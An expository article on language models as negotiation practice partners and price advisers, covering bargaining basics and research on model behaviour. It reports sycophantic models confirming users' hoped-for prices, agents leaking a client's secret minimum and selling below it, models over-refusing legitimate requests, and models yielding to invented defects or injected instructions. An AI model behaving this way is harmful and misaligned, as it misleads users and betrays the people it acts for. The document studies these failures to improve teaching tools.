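# Language models as negotiation practice partners, and the risk that agreeable models mislead users about fair prices

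## Bargaining basics and the three jobs a language model can do

Negotiation is a discussion in which parties whose interests partly conflict try to agree on terms, such as the price of a car or a salary. People have long prepared for it with books, courses and role-play with a friend or classmate. Many now also use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which learn from large amounts of text. A user can ask a model to play the seller of a car, comment on how the haggling went, or estimate what the car is worth. Developers train these models partly on users' approval, and the models tend to agree with the user. This can cost the user money in a negotiation, because the other party has no reason to agree.

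### One used car

Suppose a used car has a market value of $10,000, meaning that comparable cars sell for about that much. The seller will take no less than $9,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $11,000. These limits are their reservation prices. The prices from $9,000 to $11,000 form the bargaining range, also known as the zone of possible agreement or ZOPA. If the car sells for $10,300, the buyer pays $700 less than their limit and the seller gets $1,300 more than theirs. These two gains add up to $2,000 at any price in the range, so haggling over price alone only divides that sum.

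A reservation price depends on what a party would do without a deal, which is called their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Say a dealer has offered the seller $9,000 for the car. The buyer needs a car this week, and the only similar one nearby is at a dealer for $11,000. *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints a worked example by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin that shows how the limit moves. A man wants to buy a catering business, and his best alternative is another one at $190,000. If he values the two equally, his limit is $190,000. If he values the first one $10,000 more, his limit is $200,000, and if he values it $10,000 less, his limit is $180,000. If he then finds an equally good business for $175,000, his limit drops to $175,000 and the bargaining range shifts down with it, even though the first business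 hasn't changed.

The seller opens at $11,800. That figure is an anchor, a number mentioned early that pulls later estimates and offers towards it. It leads the buyer, who had meant to start at $8,500, to offer $8,800 instead. The seller then comes down to $11,000 and the buyer goes up to $9,600. Each move is a concession, a step from one's previous offer towards the other side's. A few rounds later they settle at $10,300.

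The influence of opening offers is well documented. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited, by 0.42 standard deviations. Ambitious first offers beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect. They also led to fewer deals (an effect of 0.42, though from only 13 estimates) and left the people who received them less satisfied. In two further experiments with 2,121 participants, the researchers traced the lost deals to anger. They found that high offers pulled counteroffers upward by bringing to mind whatever would justify the number, such as a car's low mileage or new tyres. All these effects were smaller when the parties had to settle other issues besides price.

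A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse, and some impasses are correct. If the dealer cut the price of the other car to $8,900, the buyer's limit would fall below the seller's, no bargaining range would exist, and both should turn to their alternatives. With the original limits, an impasse loses $2,000 of joint gain. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations*, a guide from a research and teaching centre at Harvard Law School, covers both the error of walking away from a deal that would have helped and the error of accepting one that is worse than the BATNA. People make the second error because they have already spent time on the talks, want to please the other side, or lack a benchmark. For example, a homeowner who has not looked up market rates may overpay a contractor without noticing.

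### What it is worth, what to ask, when to leave

"How much should I get for my car?" can mean three different things, and people who ask a language model this rarely say which they mean.

| Question | Buyer's answer | Seller's answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the car worth? | $10,000 | $10,000 | Sales of comparable cars |
| What should I offer or ask first? | $8,800, say | $11,800, say | The user's side, the likely limit of the other side, tactics |
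| When should I walk away? | Above $11,000 | Below $9,000 | The user's own BATNA |

A model can reasonably suggest an opening price of $11,800 to a car's seller and $8,800 to its buyer, because the two want opposite things. But if it estimates the car's value at $11,000 for the seller and $9,000 for the buyer, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

An opening offer is a tactic, and it can be far from the market value without misleading anyone who knows that the two differ. In the Program on Negotiation's *Anchoring Bias in Negotiation*, a seller whose car has a market value of $5,000 to $6,000 considers asking $7,000. The guide describes experiments by Daniel Ames and Malia Mason in which sellers got larger concessions from buyers when they gave a range that started at their target and went up, such as $7,000 to $7,500, than when they named a single figure. Buyers assumed that a seller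 who gave such a range had a higher reservation price. The advantage faded when the range was too wide or started too high.

The goal lies between the opening and the walk-away point. In another extract that Folberg and colleagues reprint, the negotiation teacher Richard Shell defines it as the highest result a person can legitimately expect. Shell argues that people who think only about their limit tend to settle just short of it. A buyer focused on an $11,000 limit is content to pay $10,800, but a buyer aiming for $9,700 is not. The goal has to rest on some standard or precedent, or it loses credibility in the negotiation. According to Korobkin's later work, high aspirations lead to better results on average, but also to more impasses and more disappointment.

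People use market value to justify their goals and to judge what alternatives they could probably find with a little more searching, so a wrong estimate can distort both. A seller who mistakenly believes that the car is worth $12,000 will aim higher, may refuse the dealer's $9,000 because they expect something better, and can end up turning down the buyer's $10,300.

### Standards for a fair price

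People often ask a model for the "fair" price, but fairness has more than one measure. One is fair market value, which the US tax authority, the IRS (2025), defines as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on when neither has to act and both have "reasonable knowledge of the relevant facts". A buyer who needs a car this week more or less has to act, and so may pay more than market value even if the seller doesn't deceive them.

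Another measure is the seller's cost. If the seller paid $9,500 for the car and spent $1,200 on repairs, they need $10,700 to break even. Sellers often feel that a lower price is unfair, but buyers have little reason to care what the seller spent.

A third standard is an equal split of the gain. With limits of $9,000 and $11,000, the midpoint is $10,000, which happens to match the market value in this example. If the dealer lowered the price of the rival car to $10,400, the buyer's limit would also fall to $10,400 and the equal split would fall to $9,700, but the market value would not change. The standard is also awkward to apply, because both sides would have to reveal their limits honestly and each gains by misstating its own.

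The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces attempts to say what makes an exchange fair back at least to Aristotle, who thought that a just exchange involves a kind of reciprocity in value. Philosophers still disagree about whether a competitive market price can be exploitative, with low wages as the usual test case. A language model's training doesn't settle that question, so a model asked for a fair price ought to name the standard it is using. Of the three standards, market value is the easiest for an outsider to check, because records of comparable sales exist and reservation prices stay private.

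Korobkin cites research on an "egocentric bias" in lawsuits, in which the two sides read the same facts and precedents, but each expects a better verdict for itself than the other side thinks likely. Car sellers and job candidates presumably have a similar bias before they consult a chatbot.

### Opponent, coach, adviser

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A model is sycophantic when its answer changes with the user's hopes while the facts stay the same. Agreement alone is not evidence of sycophancy, since users are sometimes right. The harm sycophancy does in bargaining depends on which of three jobs the model has.

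As a *practice opponent*, the model plays the other side. A learner rehearsing as the buyer offers $8,800 and complains about the mileage, and the simulated seller drops from $11,800 to $9,100 in two messages. A real seller with a $9,000 limit and any patience would not concede so quickly, so the learner gets no practice in responding to a refusal. Michelle Vaccaro of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented preliminary evidence of this pattern at an AI summit that the Program on Negotiation (2025) held that March. Chatbots without special instructions left their human counterparts more satisfied than human negotiators did, but got worse deals for themselves. Instructions to be warm widened that trade-off and instructions to be dominant reversed it, while a mixture of warmth and dominance improved both satisfaction and deals over the uninstructed chatbot. The results suggest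 that softness is partly a default that designers can change.

A *coach* comments on the learner's bargaining or suggests moves. It can work before, during or after the talks. At the same summit, Samuel Dinnar described bots at MIT that prepared students for a role-play and others that debriefed them, and Harang Ju described an experiment in which a model suggested chat messages during the negotiation. A coach's praise can hide a poor result. Suppose the learner buys the car for $10,900 and the coach commends a respectful tone and a quick agreement. Both remarks may be true, but useful feedback would start with the fact that the learner captured only $100 of the available $2,000.

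The *price adviser* answers questions about what something is worth and what to offer. A buyer writes, "I'm thinking this is a $9,000 car, does that sound right?" and the model replies that it does. The buyer then treats the seller's last offer of $9,800 as an insult and leaves, giving up a deal that would have left them $1,200 better off. An agreeable opponent gives the learner less practice and an agreeable coach gives less correction, but an agreeable price adviser leads to mistakes in real transactions.

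In ordinary use, one conversation often covers all three jobs. The user mentions a hoped-for price, and the model confirms it, plays a seller who accepts it, and then congratulates the user on the result. This can feel like three separate confirmations, but all three are based on the number the user typed at the start.

### Who uses these tools

Business schools were early to adopt language models as practice partners. The Thunderbird School of Global Management at Arizona State University tested its Digital Negotiation Assistant in classes during 2024 and launched it in 2025. ASU News' *AI is transforming negotiation training for the next global leaders* describes software that acts as both a spoken practice opponent and a coach. It holds the conversation, tracks the student's concessions and tone, and produces a scorecard, which can show where the student failed to hold firm on price. Its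 originator, Denis Leclerc, could no longer sit in on every pair of students. He also sees a market in companies that want to train their sales teams.

General chatbots serve the same purpose elsewhere. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *How upcoming business leaders are using AI to prep for high-stakes deal* that Alexandra Mislin, at American University's Kogod School of Business, has students talk through their assumptions with a chatbot, then give it a persona and negotiate against it. She tells them to judge its feedback critically. According to a March 2026 account, students in a five-week elective at Kellogg, Northwestern University's business school, build their own negotiation agents and can bargain with "Argus", an agent made by their professor, Leigh Thompson.

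Outside the classroom, the adviser's job seems to be the most common. Cox Automotive (2026) found that 63% of car shoppers in the second quarter of 2026 would definitely or probably use AI on their next purchase, and that 24% felt better prepared for dealers because of it. Actual use was lower. In an earlier Cox survey of 2,300 recent buyers, summarised by the Miami Herald (2026), 19% of all buyers and 25% of new-car buyers had used AI tools. Used Car News' *Shoppers Show ‘Strong Confidence’ in AI* lists price estimates among the most frequent uses, and only 22% in that survey said they would double-check what the AI found.

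Pay is the other large use. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings, though the largest group of benchmarking questions (26%) is pay calculations, which need not involve bargaining. A Harris Poll of 2,131 US adults for Ruth AI, which offers AI career advice, is more relevant to bargaining. HR Dive reports that one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. Some young professionals also practise salary talks with ChatGPT, according to Miller (2026), who runs a training company and so has an interest in the trend. The Danish finance workers' union Finansforbundet has published a negotiation expert's advice to practise on several chatbots before a pay review.

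DeRose (2025), in *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more*, reported that 18% of 1,000 employees surveyed by the pay-software company Payscale got salary information from AI assistants, and that 27% of those users said it had inflated their expectations. The second figure is based on self-reports from about 50 people. Some of them may have used a model that flattered them, but an accurate figure would also have raised an underpaid employee's expectations.

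## How a practice opponent is built and why it gives way

The simplest practice opponent is an ordinary chatbot with a page of instructions at the top of the conversation. More elaborate ones add a program that records offers, checks them against a limit or sets the prices itself. The opponent's firmness depends largely on how much of this work the designer leaves to the model.

### One turn of a practice session

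If a learner wants to practise buying the used car from the earlier example, the designer first writes the seller's role instructions, known as a system prompt. The prompt describes the car, gives the seller's reservation price of $9,000 and the dealer's offer it is based on, and lists the facts to keep private. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment with bargaining models, the prompt gives the agent a reservation price and also a BATNA, since it says the agent can always trade with the market at that price if the talks fail. The prompts in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describe the character's circumstances in more detail. One house buyer has a target of $225,000, a ceiling of $235,000, a couple of similar houses to choose from and no pressure to buy.

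The learner types, "The mileage is high. I can do $8,800." The program sends the model the role instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model has to choose a move and word it. Without further structure, it does both at once and generates its price as just another part of the sentence.

Many designs therefore divide the model's reply into parts. The prompt in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) requires a Thought, a Talk and an Action. The Thought is private reasoning, such as "$8,800 is below my limit". The Talk is the message to the other side, such as a defence of the vehicle's mileage. The Action is one of a few permitted moves, such as rejecting an offer, closing a deal or quitting.

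The last component is a check for whether the two sides have reached a deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that a price in free conversation can be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. If the seller writes "at $9,500 I'd be losing money", a program that searches for numbers might record $9,500 as an offer. In their simulator, models make and answer offers through tool calls (structured commands that a program can read) and chat through a separate command. A negotiation ends when one side accepts, one side quits or ten rounds have passed. An ordinary chatbot has no separate program to check for a deal, so the model playing the seller also decides whether a sale has been made.

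### A law-school opponent and the MIT coaches

A law teacher can build a practice opponent in the paid version of ChatGPT without programming, according to Golann's *An Essay on Whether We Can Train Bots* (2026). The teacher creates a custom chatbot, writes short role rules in a box labelled "Instructions" and uploads teaching notes under "Knowledge". Golann uploaded an outline of a negotiation textbook and one side's role-play instructions, and judged this enough for realistic bargaining.

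The first rule prohibits the bot from giving its counterpart advice. Others require it to withhold information that weakens its position, avoid proposing terms near its goal early on, and expect a minimum number of turns. Golann found that the usual advice to students was too vague for a bot. "Open outside the bargaining range, but not too far" had to become a formula, such as 25% above the estimated top of the range. The right formula also depended on the setting. In a one-time sale, the bot opened at a set percentage from the market price, but with a long-term partner it looked for terms the other side would find fair.

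In one exercise, the bot plays a landowner selling the family home to a quarry company. If the bot makes the first offer, it asks for between $650,000 and $750,000. If the company opens below $450,000, the bot must reply with a figure at least as far above $450,000 as the company's offer is below it. In Golann's example, the bot answers an offer of $300,000 with $650,000. This rule keeps the midpoint between the two positions at $450,000 or higher, so a student who opens very low can't get a price below $450,000 by splitting the difference.

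Golann reports that bots given long or complex instructions may stop playing their role or fail to follow the bargaining rules, and recommends short numbered rules with the crucial ones repeated at the end. Students who bargained hard against bots without such rules told Golann that they got unreasonably favourable terms. The essay draws on experience and students' comments, not a controlled test.

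The MIT bots mentioned earlier are coaches, but much of the method also applies to opponents. Susskind, Dinnar and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation Coaching Bots*, describe seven steps:

1. Choose the role-play.
2. Set the learning objectives.
3. Map out what the student will experience.
4. Work out the limits of the technology.
5. Write the prompts, test them and revise them.
6. Connect them to the teaching platform and test again.
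7. Repeat the process with refinements.

For the fifth step, the team divided each prompt into four parts. Substance covers what the bot may discuss and what it should ask. Style sets the bot's manner, which the team had to work on specifically because ChatGPT tended to be "very polite and accommodating". Session dynamics cover how a conversation opens, proceeds and ends. Memory is a summary that later bots can use, so a debriefing bot can compare a student's plan with the result.

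The team also wrote a separate prompt for each of the six roles in its two role-plays, so a bot coaching one party never had another party's confidential instructions. Leaving a secret out of the prompt protects it better than telling the model to keep it, because a model can't reveal a fact it doesn't have. An opponent that chooses its own prices can't be protected this way, since it needs to know its price limit.

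### Where instructions alone fail

Chat models learn to help the person who is writing to them. In a practice session that person is the learner, whose interests conflict with those of the seller the model is playing. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies this conflict in models that deal with outsiders for a client, a position much like a practice opponent's. In its worked example, a car seller asks $15,000, will accept $12,000 and wants the minimum kept secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and the agent agrees to this price, $500 below the seller's minimum, adding that the seller is "pretty motivated".

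Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 scenarios of this general kind, with a language model as the outsider. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. These nine disclosed some private fact in 12% of conversations. On a fresh set of scenarios, that rate rose to 18%, and disclosure of a private limit, such as a minimum price, rose from 2% to 9%. Three other models, including GPT-5, failed in 54% to 75% of runs, but nearly always by refusing legitimate requests. An opponent like that would protect private information, but a learner would have trouble negotiating with it.

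Better instructions had a limited effect. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one that treats the reservation price as a private limit that public offers must never reach. With these rules, one model's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but the nine better models showed no overall improvement, and the three that refused too much got worse. A simpler measure is to tell the model which facts are secret. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations among several models, every model leaked more when its prompt did not say which facts were sensitive.

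The rules also made models refuse their own client's requests in 9 of 12 test conversations, because the models mistook the client for the outsider. Adding a short tag to each message identifying the speaker cut this to 3 of 12. Practice sessions can be ambiguous in a similar way. A learner who asks "What would you accept?" may be bargaining as the buyer, or may have paused the exercise to get an explanation. A tag or a pause button could distinguish the two, reducing the risk that the model starts coaching the buyer while playing the seller.

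Another fault is conceding without getting anything in return. *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023) describes people bargaining with an early model that was selling a car. Some buyers invented defects or claimed the model had made a mistake, and it tended to accept these claims and cut the price. It sometimes ignored its price limit and its instruction to negotiate hard. It also tended to propose the midpoint between the two positions, which rewards extreme openings. If a seller at $11,800 splits the difference with a buyer at $8,800, the price is $10,300, but a buyer who opens at $7,000 gets the car for $9,400. A learner who practised against this seller would conclude that absurdly low offers work.

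Recent models are harder to fool but still respond to tone. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart. All 13 captured less of the bargaining range when the counterpart's messages gave reliable clues to its attitude than when the clues were muted, even though the clues should have helped them. The loss was between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, and it was statistically clear for nine of the models. The paper concludes that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

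A newer model is not always a firmer negotiator. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by Li and Shi, the previous version's training had included business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic removed that training after finding that it had contributed to dishonest behaviour, and the new model was more honest but "less able to negotiate good deals". Susskind and colleagues would retest their bots after any change of model, and practice opponents need retesting at least as much.

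The clearest failure is a deal beyond the reservation price, and the best models have become much better at avoiding it. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) had models bargain over 930 Amazon products. In a few dozen sessions, no price fell within both sides' limits, so any deal would break at least one of them. With ChatGPT as the seller, GPT-4 as the buyer still made a deal in 7% of these sessions, and ChatGPT as the buyer in 19%.

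Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five later models, whose prompts required them to calculate their gain before deciding. When a bargaining range existed, each model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time. When none existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that bargained hard. o3 never sold at a loss. An average can therefore hide how an opponent behaves under pressure, and many learners want to practise applying pressure.

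In TERMS-Bench, seven of the 13 models committed no serious violations, which include invalid moves as well as broken limits, in 1,800 negotiations each. The worst model committed them in 2.1% of its negotiations. Smaller open models are still much worse at keeping to their limits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B sold below cost in 36% of runs and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did in 15%. The Qwen model stopped selling below cost after training on automatically scored negotiations. A school that runs a small model to save money should not assume that it will hold a limit as the leading models do.

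A program can also easily prevent the fault by comparing the price with the limit before it confirms a deal. The model could still drop to $9,000 in three messages or reveal the limit to the learner.

### Letting a program set the number

The main alternative, which predates ChatGPT, takes decisions about price away from the language model. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He He, Derek Chen and colleagues split the work between a manager that chose an action, such as a counteroffer, and a generator that put it into words. They trained the system on dialogues in which people bargained over items from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) reports that the split led to more agreements and avoided the degenerate behaviour that came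 from training strategy and language together on results.

In *Show, Price and Negotiate*, Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2019) used separate networks to set the price and write the words. One small network chose among six actions: keep talking, concede, make a final offer, accept, reject or quit. If the action called for a new price, a second network, the price adjuster, chose how much to change the price. The language network wrote a sentence with a placeholder for the number, which the system then filled in.

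This fixed a problem with earlier systems, which treated prices as ordinary words and could contradict themselves. One agreed on $639 and then offered $720. In these systems, final offers contradicted the earlier bargaining in 6% to 17% of cases. The rate fell to zero once a separate network chose the action, even before the researchers added the price adjuster. The adjuster brought the agreed prices closer to those that people had reached for the same items, cutting the average gap from $152 to $132.

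Xia and colleagues applied the idea to large language models. An offer generator set the buyer's price by a fixed rule, and a language model, called the narrator, wrote the message around it. The buyer's deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and profits rose about tenfold. The 26.67% reflects how poorly the models of that time bargained as buyers. A high deal rate is also easy to get. In TERMS-Bench, a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer closed 99.9% of possible deals but captured only 39% of the bargaining range. Claude Opus 4.6 closed about as many deals and captured 69% of the range.

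Several recent systems keep this division. *FishBargain* (2025), an assistant for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, draws each counteroffer at random between two bounds, taking into account the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price, and a language model then words it. Nguyen and colleagues built a similar system for freight brokers, who negotiate rates with trucking companies. A formula sets every price and the model only translates, so a trucker can't change the rate by slipping new instructions into a message. In simulations with invented loads, the formula achieved about the same savings and agreement rates as a 20-billion-parameter model that bargained freely.

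The counterpart in TERMS-Bench is closest to what a practice opponent needs, although its purpose is to test models. A program decides whether to accept, walk away or make an offer, and GPT-5.2 only puts that decision into words. The program never accepts a price worse than its limit. It walks away only after a grace period, and only if the current offer is worse than the limit. To make an offer, it closes part of the gap between its last price and its limit. A seller at $11,000 with a limit of $9,000 who closes 20% of the gap moves to $10,600. The share of the gap it closes grows with the seller's urgency, changes with its temperament and depends partly on how much the other side has just conceded. The program adds a little random variation, but never lets the seller go below its limit or raise its price again.

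A designer who uses such a program can leave the reservation price out of the model's instructions so that the model can't reveal it. The model may still undermine the program in other ways. For example, if it calls $10,600 "my absolute lowest" and the program offers $10,200 in the next round, the learner has practised against a seller whose stated limits are unreliable. TERMS-Bench reduces this risk by choosing a posture for each message (concede, hold or pressure) after the program sets the price.

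### A concession rule and its weaknesses

The best-known pricing rule depends only on time. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to work by Faratin and others on automated negotiators. For a seller or a buyer it can take this form:

offer(t) = P0 + (R − P0)(t/T)^(1/b)

P0 is the opening offer, R is the reservation price, t is the current round and T is the last round. The fraction t/T grows from 0 to 1, so the offer moves from P0 to R. The number b sets how quickly the opponent concedes. If b is below 1, the opponent holds firm and concedes late; if b is 1, it concedes the same amount every round; and if b is above 1, it makes most of its concessions early.

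For example, a car seller might open at $12,000, with a limit of $9,000 and up to 10 rounds to bargain. Halfway through, t/T is 0.5. If b is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and 0.5 squared is 0.25, so the seller has given up a quarter of the $3,000 range and asks $11,250. If b is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the seller has given up about $2,120 and asks about $9,880.

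| Round | Firm seller (b = 0.5) | Steady seller (b = 1) | Yielding seller (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,970 | $11,700 | $11,050 |
| 3 | $11,730 | $11,100 | $10,360 |
| 5 | $11,250 | $10,500 | $9,880 |
| 8 | $10,080 | $9,600 | $9,320 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The rule also needs a condition for accepting an offer. The freight system accepts when the other side's price is at least as good as the offer it is about to make. If the learner offers $10,000 and doesn't change the offer, the yielding seller agrees in round 5 and the firm one in round 9. A teacher can therefore make the same exercise easier or harder by changing one number, and every student in a class can face the same seller.

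However, the rule rewards waiting. A learner who repeats "$9,000" every round gets the car at the seller's minimum in round 10, whatever the value of b. The freight system avoids this by conceding towards a target and keeping its true limit in reserve. A car seller built the same way might stop at $9,600.

A fixed curve can also reveal the limit even if the opponent never states it. The firm seller's first concession is $30, which under the rule is one hundredth of the total. A learner who knew the rule could work out the total of $3,000, and therefore the $9,000 limit, after a single round. Few learners will do this calculation, but someone who repeats the exercise will soon learn the pattern. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) treats this as a privacy problem for agents that bargain for real clients. Randomising the offers cut an observer's accuracy in inferring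 the client's limit by 43% to 50%, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. A practice opponent needs some randomness too, but its concessions must still carry information because learners are there partly to practise reading them.

Another difficulty arises when the seller's limit changes during the talks. Suppose the steady seller is asking $10,500 in round 5 when a dealer offers $10,200 for the car, which raises the seller's limit. Recalculating the curve gives $10,920 for round 6, so the seller would go back on its last offer. Nguyen and colleagues solve this by finding the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continuing from there, which would make the seller's next price $10,380.

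None of these fixes makes the seller respond to what the learner says. Shah and colleagues describe human negotiators as adjusting their openings, pace and flexibility to the balance of power and to informal cues, which a clock-driven seller doesn't do. The TERMS-Bench counterpart does react to the size and speed of the other side's concessions, but its pricing formulas have no term for the reasons a learner gives. A learner who showed it a mechanic's report listing $800 of necessary repairs could get the same price as one who only complained about the car's colour.

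A designer could have the model judge each argument and have the program lower the price when the argument is good. This would make the seller more realistic, but the price would again depend on the model's judgement, and a learner might lower the price by inventing a fault in the gearbox.

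## Whether practice opponents behave like real buyers and sellers

A human seller might believe the story about the gearbox too. A practice opponent should fall for false claims and yield to pressure about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. Researchers test this by putting people and models in the same situations and comparing what they say and decide.

A model can write like a real person but make different decisions. Suppose a learner practises selling the used car from the earlier example. The simulated buyer writes short, slightly impatient messages, complains about the mileage, haggles for a while and buys the car. Each message could have come from a real buyer, but many real buyers would have written "let me think about it" early on and never come back. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses the term "decision fidelity" for how closely simulated people's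 decisions match real ones. Simulated customers with high decision fidelity resist, hesitate, lose interest and buy about as often as real customers in the same position.

### Sounding like a customer

Most of this research concerns user simulators, models that play customers so that developers can test or train other AI systems without hiring people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and dealt with the same AI agent. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in style, the information it gave, its questions and complaints, the agent's success rate, and its ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with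 other people scored 92.7.

Simulators and people also differed in style. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people gave these details gradually. People were more likely to complain, for instance by calling a fee ridiculous, while simulators more often suggested trying something else.

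These habits seem to have made the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. However, the people were playing roles too. The researchers had told them what to ask for, so the study can't show whether simulators give up on a purchase when real customers would.

Designers can correct much of the style. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personas for simulated customers, compares the resulting conversations with real ones and revises itself to make them more similar. Its best personas gave practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. In the paper's test, sixteen people read 87 customer-service conversations and judged 80.4% of the improved simulators to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the ordinary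 simulators.

The personas changed how the simulated customers behaved, but not what they wanted. A customer who came to exchange a pair of shoes might be impatient or forgetful, but still wanted the exchange. A car buyer built this way could seem like a real person to a learner and still buy the car every time.

### Customers who lose interest

Chen collected 2,790 conversations in which a language model tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to real parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. The buyers' conversations stop at the payment, so later messages could not reveal the outcome.

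If a simulator plays a whole conversation, it soon drifts away from what the real customer said, and the two become hard to compare. Chen therefore compared one message at a time:

1. Take a real conversation and stop it just before one of the parent's messages.
2. Give the simulator everything written so far and a profile of the parent, and ask it for the parent's next message.
3. Have another language model sort the real message and the simulated one into one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
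4. Subtract the real score from the simulated score.

For example, one real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting, while the simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering. The difference of +3 means the simulated parent showed much more interest than the real one.

Chen used a Claude model to simulate the parents at three points in each of 374 conversations. The average error was +0.09 for parents who later paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. The simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as the real ones.

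| Stage of the message | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator mostly exaggerated how seriously people were thinking about the offer. It did this for buyers too, although their small average error hides it. Among non-buyers, Claude classified 4.3% of both the real and the simulated messages as coming from someone about to buy. A simulator based on a DeepSeek model made nearly the same errors. When Chen had a DeepSeek model sort the messages instead of Claude, the gap between buyers and non-buyers grew slightly.

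The error was largest after a sales pitch, when real parents were considering the purchase in 45% of their replies and simulated parents in 75%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pushed for a decision, 18.9% of real parents resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. Chen concludes that software trained on such simulators would learn to pitch and push too much. The figures support a slightly milder conclusion, because real parents also showed far more interest after a pitch than after a neutral question. Outright resistance to a pitch differed by only six percentage points, so most of the extra "considering" replies replaced milder interest rather than refusals.

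Chen tried to correct this in 200 conversations by telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or evasive. The average error across all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04, and simulated non-buyers resisted almost as often as real ones. However, simulated buyers became too reluctant, with an average error of −0.19, while non-buyers remained slightly too keen at +0.10. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

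That conclusion is probably too strong, because the conversation so far doesn't determine who will eventually pay. Suppose 100 parents' conversations have gone the same way so far, and half of the parents will buy. Of the buyers, 10% are about to write something dismissive, compared with 30% of the non-buyers. A perfect simulator with only the conversation to go on would be dismissive 20% of the time. It would look too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, which is the pattern Chen found after adding the instruction. Some of the remaining gap is therefore unavoidable, but the study can't show how much. The average error is better evidence of a fault. The ordinary simulator was too interested overall, and a simple instruction removed most of that error.

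A practice opponent also has an advantage over Chen's simulator, because its designer can decide in advance that the buyer will leave and put that in the instructions. A model that follows those instructions doesn't have to guess from the conversation which customers will lose interest.

The study covers one company, whose customers were parents acting for their children in a culture where, as Chen notes, people often refuse indirectly. Nobody checked the language model's sorting against human judgements. Chen also tested only the next message, so the errors might grow over a whole conversation. Even so, the customers were deciding whether to spend their own money, unlike role-players in a laboratory.

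### Offers, concessions and deals

Haggling allows a more direct comparison, because prices are easier to measure than interest. *Language of Bargaining* (2023) reports an experiment in which people bargained over a house, either in conversation or by exchanging only numbers. The average price was the same in both cases, but people who could talk made fewer offers, finished sooner, were more likely to reach a deal and agreed on prices that varied less.

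*LLM Rationalis?* used these human results as a benchmark for four small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The house had an asking price of $240,000, the seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 100 times. The median price among people was $230,000, halfway between the two reservation prices. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The other two models' prices also favoured the buyer, with medians of $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

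The buyers' offers centred on $225,000 for every model and about $230,000 for people. The paper defines this figure, which it calls the "anchor", as the centre of a fitted curve in one place and as the first offer in another, so it is uncertain evidence of how people opened. People tended to hold their position and then concede in a short burst. On an index where values near 1 mean a short burst and those near 0 mean steady concessions, human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored 0.008.

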